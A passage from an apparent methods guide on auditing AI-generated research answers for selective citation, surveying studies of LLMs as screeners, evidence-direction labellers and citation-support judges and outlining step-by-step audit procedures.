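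Medical reviews provide a more realistic test. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 284 conclusions from Cochrane reviews. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions 62% of the time. Its accuracy was 92% when every study agreed with the review and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues blame a lack of scepticism towards weak studies, which persisted when they told models to grade the evidence.

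That explanation is plausible, but a model could also fail because it doesn't combine the small studies statistically, as reviewers do. The combined result can differ from what each study found on its own. DeepSeek V3 also decided which studies agreed with each review, so part of the contrast in its own scores comes from how it sorted them.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. A model might therefore pass over a contrary study in favor of a weaker claim that many websites have copied.

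Newer models differ greatly in how much they use a source's track record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) showed models two sources that disagreed, then swapped the sources' records of past accuracy. A model that relied on those records should switch sides. GPT-6 Sol always did, an effect of 100 percentage points. The effect was 33 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for Qwen3.8-27B, although all four identified the better record at least 98% of the time. GPT-5.4 instead responded strongly to whether reports came from independent evidence (70 points), which hardly affected GPT-6 Sol (0.7 points). Giving two Qwen models an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points, compared with giving them a structured record of the same evidence. Stating the quality standard in the prompt may therefore help, at least for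 some models.

Models also have trouble judging how much a new result should change a conclusion, as question 3 requires. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models real biological results one at a time and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%. Both changed their estimates by more than the results justified. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way, and too much to broad summaries only indirectly related to the hypothesis. An evaluator who asks a model whether an omitted study matters should therefore check the model's answer against the weighted pool.

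## Which checks can be automated, and how accurately

An audit of 250 questions with 20 eligible sources each needs 5,000 direction labels. Someone also has to screen sources for every pool and check whether each citation supports its claim. Few evaluators could pay people to do all of this. Language models can do much of it, but they are far more accurate at some tasks than at others.

| Task | Human involvement |
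|---|---|
| Extracting citations and testing links | Almost none |
| Searching for a candidate pool | An expert writes or checks the search |
| Screening | People check a sample and settle disagreements |
| Labelling evidence direction | People label a sample from both sides |
| Judging citation support | People label a sample |
| Assessing risk of bias | An expert decides, using facts that software collects |
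| Judging whether an omission matters | An expert decides |

Most of the models in the studies below date from 2025 or early 2026, so current ones may do better.

### Citations, searches and screening

Extracting citations hardly needs a language model. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used software that reads a report's formatting to pair each claim with its link. It found 624 pairs in one long report. Another program requested each address and counted the link as working if the server returned the normal success code. By this test, 98.4% of links worked. A login page can return the same code, so the test shows only that the address returns a page, which may not be the cited source.

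Plain text matching can also check most reference details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), it settled 94.1% of the fields. An LLM judge and a person both labelled a sample of 521 of the remaining fields and agreed on 419 (80%). The judge tended to label a preprint and its published version as a mismatch, while the person recognised them as the same work. That mistake could lead an audit to count one study twice.

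There is much less evidence on automated searching. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a workflow that screens articles, extracts data and assesses risk of bias, but does not automate searching. On 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64. The project also updated the reviews, so some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews.

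Models can also fail to retrieve a document they have correctly identified. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, found that four models gave trials' registration numbers correctly but could not retrieve the public protocols. The study tested 2025 chat models with no extra features switched on, and an agent with good search tools would probably do better. For now, it seems safest to have an expert write the search and test it against known contrary studies.

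Automation looks strongest at screening. The otto-SR researchers tested their system on 32,357 records from five reviews, using the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening as the standard. It kept 96.7% of the eligible studies and rejected 97.9% of the others, while graduate-level human researchers kept 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. At those rates, otto-SR would on average miss fewer than one of the 20 eligible studies in the invented example, and the human researchers would miss nearly four. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best model found every eligible study in a set of 800 records from 23 Cochrane reviews, and the best human found 77.5%. However, the researchers had used the same records to choose their prompts.

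Other set-ups do much worse:

- *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* screened titles and abstracts for five reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept 90–100% of the eligible studies, but Qwen 2.5 kept only 77–89%.
- *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tried 515 prompts on open models. On average they kept 83.6% of the eligible studies but rejected only 36.6% of the rest.
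- In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two models running on local computers kept 67.5% and 80%. The researchers judged this too low to let either exclude studies alone.

These figures don't show whether the missed studies were mostly contrary, which matters more to an audit of omissions than the total. Rechecking a sample of exclusions won't settle it either. In the invented record of exclusions, 430 records were excluded before anyone read the full text. If people rechecked 100 of these at random and found none eligible, the rest could still include as many as 11 eligible reports. Their time would be better spent having two different models screen everything, then reading each record that only one model accepted.

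### Labelling evidence direction

An audit needs a measure of how well a model labels a study's bearing on a stated claim. None of the recent studies measured exactly this, but the closest ones tested related judgments.

Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, used Qwen3-Max to label whether one paper cites another positively, neutrally or negatively. The model's labels matched a person's on 83% of 150 passages (kappa 0.74). Of the 74 passages the person labelled neutral, the model labelled 16 positive and only three negative. At those rates, with positive scored as +1 and negative as −1, a pool of entirely neutral sources would average (16 - 3)/74 = +0.18. The person was Ding, the first author, who worked from the same instructions as the model, which probably raised their agreement.

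*Citing Less Critically* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to label whether a citing sentence supports the cited work, contrasts with it or only mentions it. On sentences written by people, agreement between the model's labels and the majority label of three annotators had a kappa of 0.60, and most disagreements were over what counts as a mere mention. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the direction of whole answers about medical treatments. The researchers consider this easier than matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, the task that Polzak and colleagues set. Their view is plausible but doesn't establish how accurate the labels were.

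Careful preparation seems to help. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) studied whether authors treat certain models of the mind as real mechanisms or as useful mathematics. Experts wrote the coding rules and labelled examples, and the researchers tuned one prompt for three leading models. The prompt scored 0.76 for reliability on held-out quotations. On 6,858 quotations from 210 articles, the three models ranked the articles almost identically (correlations of 0.96–0.97), though they agreed less on single quotations. Averages over many labels therefore vary less between models than individual labels do, but all three models could still share a mistake.

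Disagreement between models shows which labels people should check first. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other on 93% of the texts that different models labelled alike, but on only 60% of those the models labelled differently. An expert's label on a disputed source may therefore also be wrong.

Extracting plain facts, such as sample size, is easier. In a check of 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR got 93.1% right, compared with 79.7% for people. Questions with several correct answers are harder. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), GPT-5 matched human data on 84% of fields that allowed one choice but only 66% of those that allowed several.

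### Typed claim networks

A typed claim network records each citing paper's claims about the paper it cites, and whether they are favorable. The idea predates current language models. Shotton (2010), in *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology*, defined 23 relationships between citing and cited works, including positive ones such as "confirms" and negative ones such as "refutes". He hoped that authors or others would add these labels to references, and gave Greenberg's network as an example of what such data could reveal. But adding the labels by hand takes a lot of work.

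Ding and colleagues automated the labelling. For each pair of papers, their software gathers every paragraph in which one cites the other. Qwen3-Max then writes a sentence stating the claim in each paragraph and labels the claim as a critique, an adoption, a benchmark (a comparison of results), neutral, or a combination of the first three. This produced 8,260 claims, including 723 critiques, from 127 papers in one area of computer vision. The model's labels matched the human annotator's most closely on critiques (kappa 0.90).

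An auditor could use a network like this to quickly see who has criticised a study that an answer cites without reservation. The network could also help find cases of Greenberg's diversion, in which a citation changes a paper's meaning. But like a pool built from reference lists, it would under-represent studies that few people cite. The corpus also over-represents famous work, because the researchers started from ten core papers and added the most-cited papers linked to each.

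Summarizing the network can create false balance. To report how a field regards a paper, the software drops neutral claims and gives the model writing the report up to 15 claims of each remaining type, chosen for variety. If a paper had 150 adoptions and 15 critiques, the model would receive 15 of each.

### Extracting a scientific consensus

Physicists still disagree about why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what the field as a whole believes about this question. They collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity and kept the most-cited 10% from each year. GPT-5-mini then scored each remaining paper from 0 to 5 for its support of each of nine explanations, and 5,446 papers had at least one score above zero.

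The researchers also calculated an adjusted score that gives more weight to cited papers and newer methods:

adjusted score = constant × score × citations × average of e^(-0.05 × age of each method in years)

Suppose the model gives two papers the top score for supporting different explanations. The first has 100 citations and uses a 50-year-old method, while the second has 300 citations and uses a ten-year-old method. The second paper will count about 22 times as much as the first, even though the model scored their support equally.

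For superconductors that are pure elements, this weighting shifted the apparent consensus away from electron-phonon coupling, which involves vibrations of the crystal, and toward other explanations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weighting can reveal emerging reinterpretations. But electron-phonon coupling is the textbook explanation for elements such as lead, and much of the evidence for it is old. A formula that discounts old methods could therefore lower the score for electron-phonon coupling even if nobody had changed their mind.

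Weighting by citations also brings a field's citation bias into the estimate. If the ten supporting studies in the invented example had twice as many citations as the contrary ones, the pool's average would move from 0 to (20 - 10)/(20 + 10) = +0.33. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish supportive citations from critical ones, so a paper that many others refute would get more weight.

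The scores changed little when the researchers reworded the prompts or switched between OpenAI models on a sample of 50 papers. The scores therefore seem consistent, but they could still be wrong, because a model can misread a paper the same way every time. An extracted consensus could help an evaluator find studies, but it seems to depend too much on the choice of weights to be the standard for judging an answer.

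### The July 2026 calibration of eight judges

Leung and colleagues measured how well LLM judges check citations. They generated a report on 25 topics, from black holes to beekeeping, and planted errors, such as wrong dates and reversed causes, in about 60% of its cited claims. Six models labelled whether each cited page was relevant to its claim and whether it supported the claim. A person reviewed all 1,248 labels and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. The researchers then scored eight judges against the final labels.

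| Judge | Relevance (F1) | Support (F1) | Support (kappa) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.701 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.724 | 0.653 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.632 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.580 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.615 | 14 |
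| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.590 | 1 |

The F1 confidence intervals for support all overlap, so that ranking could be due to chance. The leaders in both F1 columns, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, had an advantage because they were among the six models that drafted the labels. On the disputed cases alone, Opus 4.6's support score fell to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini came first with 0.780.

The direction of a judge's errors matters more here than its F1 score. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have similar F1 scores on support, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the good citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The published scores imply that they accepted about 14% and 2% of the bad ones, respectively. If 80 of 100 citations in an ordinary answer were good, GPT-5.4-mini would pass about 68 of the 100 and GPT-OSS-120B about 43. A developer who switched judges between two versions of a product could easily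 mistake this difference for a change in the product.

The test used a single document, and only 18.4% of its citations counted as supporting their claims, so the error rates might differ on ordinary answers. Judges also do better when they have less to read. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a DeepSeek judge and two people decided whether short quotations supported 70 clinical claims, and kappa was 0.81 to 0.86 for every pair of raters. The support judge in the DeepTRACE audit had a correlation of only 0.62 with human annotators. Support checks can therefore run on every citation if people label enough of them to measure the chosen judge's errors on the kind of answer being checked.

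### Risk of bias

Results for RoB 2, Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials, range from near-perfect to barely better than chance. The otto-SR researchers report an agreement of 0.98 on Gwet's AC2, which is less affected than kappa when most trials get the same rating. On 100 trials, Nyrhi and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.06 to 0.13 for four models. Those models also scored only 0.17 to 0.45 on AC2, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap. The reference standard may explain more of it, because people re-examined the original ratings for otto-SR, while Nyrhi and colleagues used the ratings as published.

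Human ratings are themselves an unreliable standard. Nyrhi and colleagues cite typical kappas of 0.15 to 0.20 between trained reviewers using RoB 2. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who appraised 24 papers on microbes and cancer also agreed poorly (0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure).

The part of RoB 2 on selective reporting is the most relevant to this kind of audit. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with a human panel on 50 trials. Agreement (kappa) on this part was 0.37 between o3 and the panel, and 0.22 between the panel and the original reviews. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) tested o3-mini on 29 trials, and it got 69%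 right on selective reporting. But 21 of the 29 were low risk, so rating every trial as low risk would have scored 72%.

A model can also give a correct rating for invented reasons. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, had GPT-5 and two older models assess 97 trials. The models were right 90–98% of the time on a simplified two-way scale, but the trial report supported only 60–65% of their outputs. GPT-5 judged whether the outputs were supported and found its own supported most often, so these figures may be too high.

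Narrower questions are easier to automate. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* used o3-mini to check 33 articles against 22 predefined criteria. The model's accuracy averaged 91.9%, and the work cost under $6, compared with about $650 for people. Software could therefore collect facts such as how researchers measured an outcome or how many participants dropped out. An expert would still have to decide how much each flaw counts.

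### Whether an omission matters

LLM judges often fail to notice missing text, and there seems to be no direct test of whether they can tell which missing studies matter. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes an evaluator that finds the main differences between two research reports, checks important claims against sources and picks the more useful report. The evaluator matched people's choices on 69 of 80 pairs. The researchers also tested it on 119 controlled changes to reports, where people agreed on how each change had affected quality. Its average F1 across the three possible verdicts (better, worse or tied) was 64.2%, compared with 37.8% when a judge scored each report separately.

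An evaluator could adapt this by showing a judge two versions of an answer, with and without a sentence about the omitted contrary studies. A third version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show whether the judge just prefers longer answers. The judge's choices would help sort a long list of omissions, but 64.2% is too low to rely on them for deciding which omissions were justified. An expert should decide that, preferably without knowing which side each omission helps.

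### How labelling errors create false findings

Suppose that a judge labels 95% of supporting studies and 85% of contrary studies correctly. On a pool with ten of each, it would on average produce these totals:

- labelled supporting = (10 × 0.95) + (10 × 0.15) = 11
- labelled contrary = (10 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.85) = 9

The pool now appears to average +0.1 instead of 0. An 11-9 split would be unremarkable in one pool. But over 250 such pools, the judge would label about 2,750 of 5,000 studies as supporting, and the imbalance would be statistically significant in any test that ignored labelling errors.

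If people have measured the judge's error rates, the evaluator can work backwards:

true supporting share = (labelled share - error rate on contrary studies) / (accuracy on supporting studies - error rate on contrary studies)

= (0.55 - 0.15)/(0.95 - 0.15) = 0.40/0.80 = 50%

Using different labellers for the pool and the citations can make a fair answer look biased. If people labelled the pool and the judge labelled only the cited set, an answer citing equal numbers from each side would appear to lean by 0.1. Having the judge label both removes this false lean but shrinks real gaps. The invented answer's six citations would average +0.9 and its pool +0.1, so the gap would be 0.8 instead of 1.

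The correction's accuracy depends on how accurately the error rates are measured. With 100 human-labelled studies on each side, the corrected share would have a margin of error of at least ±5 percentage points, or ±0.1 in evidence direction, which is as large as the false lean the correction is meant to remove. The correction also works only for averages over many answers. Applied to the invented answer alone, with all six sources labelled supporting, it gives an impossible share of (1 - 0.15)/0.80 = 106%.

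People should check a random sample of all the sources in the pools. If they check only studies that the judge labelled contrary, they'll learn how often that label is right, but not how many contrary studies the judge mislabelled as supporting.

### When the judge shares the tested model's leanings

A judge's error rates may vary from question to question. If it learned in training that X raises the risk of Y, it might read a contrary study as mixed or even supporting. The model under test may have learned the same thing from similar text. These invented figures show how average accuracy could hide the problem:

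| Judge's answer without sources | Supporting studies labelled correctly | Contrary studies labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 97% | 75% |
| No | 80% | 96% |
| Average | 88.5% | 85.5% |

On average, the judge seems to treat both sides about equally. But when it leans towards yes, it labels a pool of 10 supporting and 10 opposing studies as roughly 12 and 8, which raises the pool's average from 0 to +0.22. If the tested model also leans towards yes and cites six supporting studies, the judge's labels for those six will average +0.94. The gap between the cited studies and the pool then shrinks from 1 to 0.72, mostly because the judge has shifted the pool's average towards the model's own view. Correcting with the judge's average error rates would not fix this, so the evaluator should measure error rates separately for questions on which the judge leans each way.

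A simple first check on a model judge is to compare its labels with those from another company's model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* used an OpenAI model to classify answers from chatbots, including OpenAI's. To test for favouritism, the researchers had a Mistral model reclassify 250 of the OpenAI answers, and the labels matched for 97.2% of them. But models from different companies can make the same errors if they were trained on the same websites, so agreement between them can't replace human labels.

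*Citing Less Critically* shows why people should label both sides of a comparison. Language models rewrote citations from human papers, and an LLM judge rated the rewrites as less critical than the originals. Three people labelled a sample of both to check that the judge wasn't just scoring machine-written text as warmer.

| Labeller | Contrasting citations, original to rewritten | Supporting citations, original to rewritten |
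|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 26% to 18% | 37% to 55% |
| Gemini judge | 35% to 19% | 34% to 56% |
| DeepSeek judge | 27% to 9% | 22% to 39% |

People and the judges all found that the share of contrasting citations fell, so the change was not just an artefact of the judge. Its size is less certain, because people measured a fall of eight percentage points and the judges measured 16 to 18, although people labelled only 90 sentences. This discrepancy would have gone unnoticed if people had labelled only the originals.

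In an audit of selective quotation, the sample that people label should likewise include supporting and contrary studies, both cited and uncited. As with screening, neither the judge nor the people should see the answer while they label.

A majority vote can still give the wrong label. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared human and LLM coding of teachers' messages without knowing which was which. The expert preferred the human version 51.5% of the time, and on several codes preferred the LLM's reading even though the human coders agreed with each other. When people and the judge disagree systematically, an expert should reread some of those studies before concluding that the judge is wrong.

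### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What can be automated | What it detects | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation support check | Answer and cited pages | Nearly everything, with a human sample | Claims that their citations don't support | Misses omitted sources |
| Cited and uncited sources compared | Candidate pools for many questions | Most screening and labelling, and the statistics | A preference for one side's sources | Other features of the sources may explain the difference |
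| Citations traced to original studies | Cited pages and their references | Most of the tracing | Many citations that rest on a few studies | Can penalise the use of good reviews |
| Plan compared with the answer | A plan saved before the search | Most of the comparison | Departures that favour the conclusion | The plan may be vague or one-sided |
| Test of excess significance | Effect sizes and standard errors | Data extraction and calculation | Too many significant results | Depends on assumed power, and can't show who did the selecting |
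| Stage-by-stage log analysis | Full search log and a pool | Everything except the human sample of labels | Where contrary evidence dropped out | Commercial logs leave out much of what the model read |
| Paired search runs | A search tool the evaluator controls | Running and comparing searches | What caused an imbalance in the documents read | The real product may search differently |
| Framing pairs | Repeated access to the system | Running and most scoring | Sources that change with the user's view | A badly worded question can ask for one side |
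| Matched studies | A closed document collection | Drafting and running, while people check the match | Whether a study's result affects its citation | Small differences in wording or timing |
| Reversal test | Sources the evaluator can edit | Editing and running, while people check the edits | Answers that don't follow the evidence | Traces of the original result |
| Fact list for each source | Full text of the cited sources | Listing and checking facts, with a human sample | Results and qualifiers missing from the answer | Misses most omissions |
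| Three questions about an omitted source | Candidate pool and an expert | Collecting the facts | Whether leaving it out was justified | Quality standards that favour one side |

### A minimum audit of a finished answer

Someone who has only the answer can still check it in an afternoon if the literature is small:

1. Write down the claim and what would count as a relevant study. Then find a recent systematic review on the question and use its included studies as the pool. Add newer studies by searching for both possible results. If there is no review, the search has to be wider and the conclusion more cautious.

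2. Run an automatic support check on every citation, and read the pages behind any that fail.

3. Label the direction of each study in the pool and each cited source by hand. With about 20 abstracts, this is quicker than calibrating a judge.

4. Read the abstract and the stated limitations of each cited study, and note any unfavourable result or qualifier that the answer leaves out.

5. For each important omission, ask the three questions about whether it was justified.

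This check can show that an answer quotes its sources selectively, but not that the system usually does so, or at which step it lost the contrary studies.

### A fuller audit with the logs

An evaluator who has the logs and can rerun the system can test for both. An audit of 100 questions, each asked in three wordings with five runs per wording, would produce 1,500 answers. If answers vary as much as in the earlier sample-size example, the average gap for neutral questions would have a margin of error of about ±0.09.

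1. Build the pools before running the system. An expert checks each search, two models screen the results, and people read whatever the models disagree on.

2. Have two judges from different companies label the direction of every source. People then label a random sample of at least 100 supporting and 100 contrary studies, including cited and uncited ones, and settle the judges' disagreements.

3. Run a neutral version and a framing pair for each question within a few days. Save the full search log, including the probability of choosing each document if the search tool records it.

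4. Calculate the evidence direction at each stage, corrected for the judges' errors. Then fit the regression on potential citations twice, with and without search rank.

5. Where the loss occurs at the citing step, have the model write the answer again from the same documents. Where it occurs earlier, use paired searches that change one stage at a time.

6. On a subset of questions, use matched studies to test whether a study's result affects its chance of citation, and reverse the cited studies to see whether the answer changes.

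7. Check a sample of cited sources against their fact lists, and have an expert review a random sample of omissions without seeing the answer's conclusion.

If money is short, the reversal tests and rewritten answers can wait until the first four steps show a gap. The human labels are needed before then, because without them we can't tell whether the judges caused the gap.
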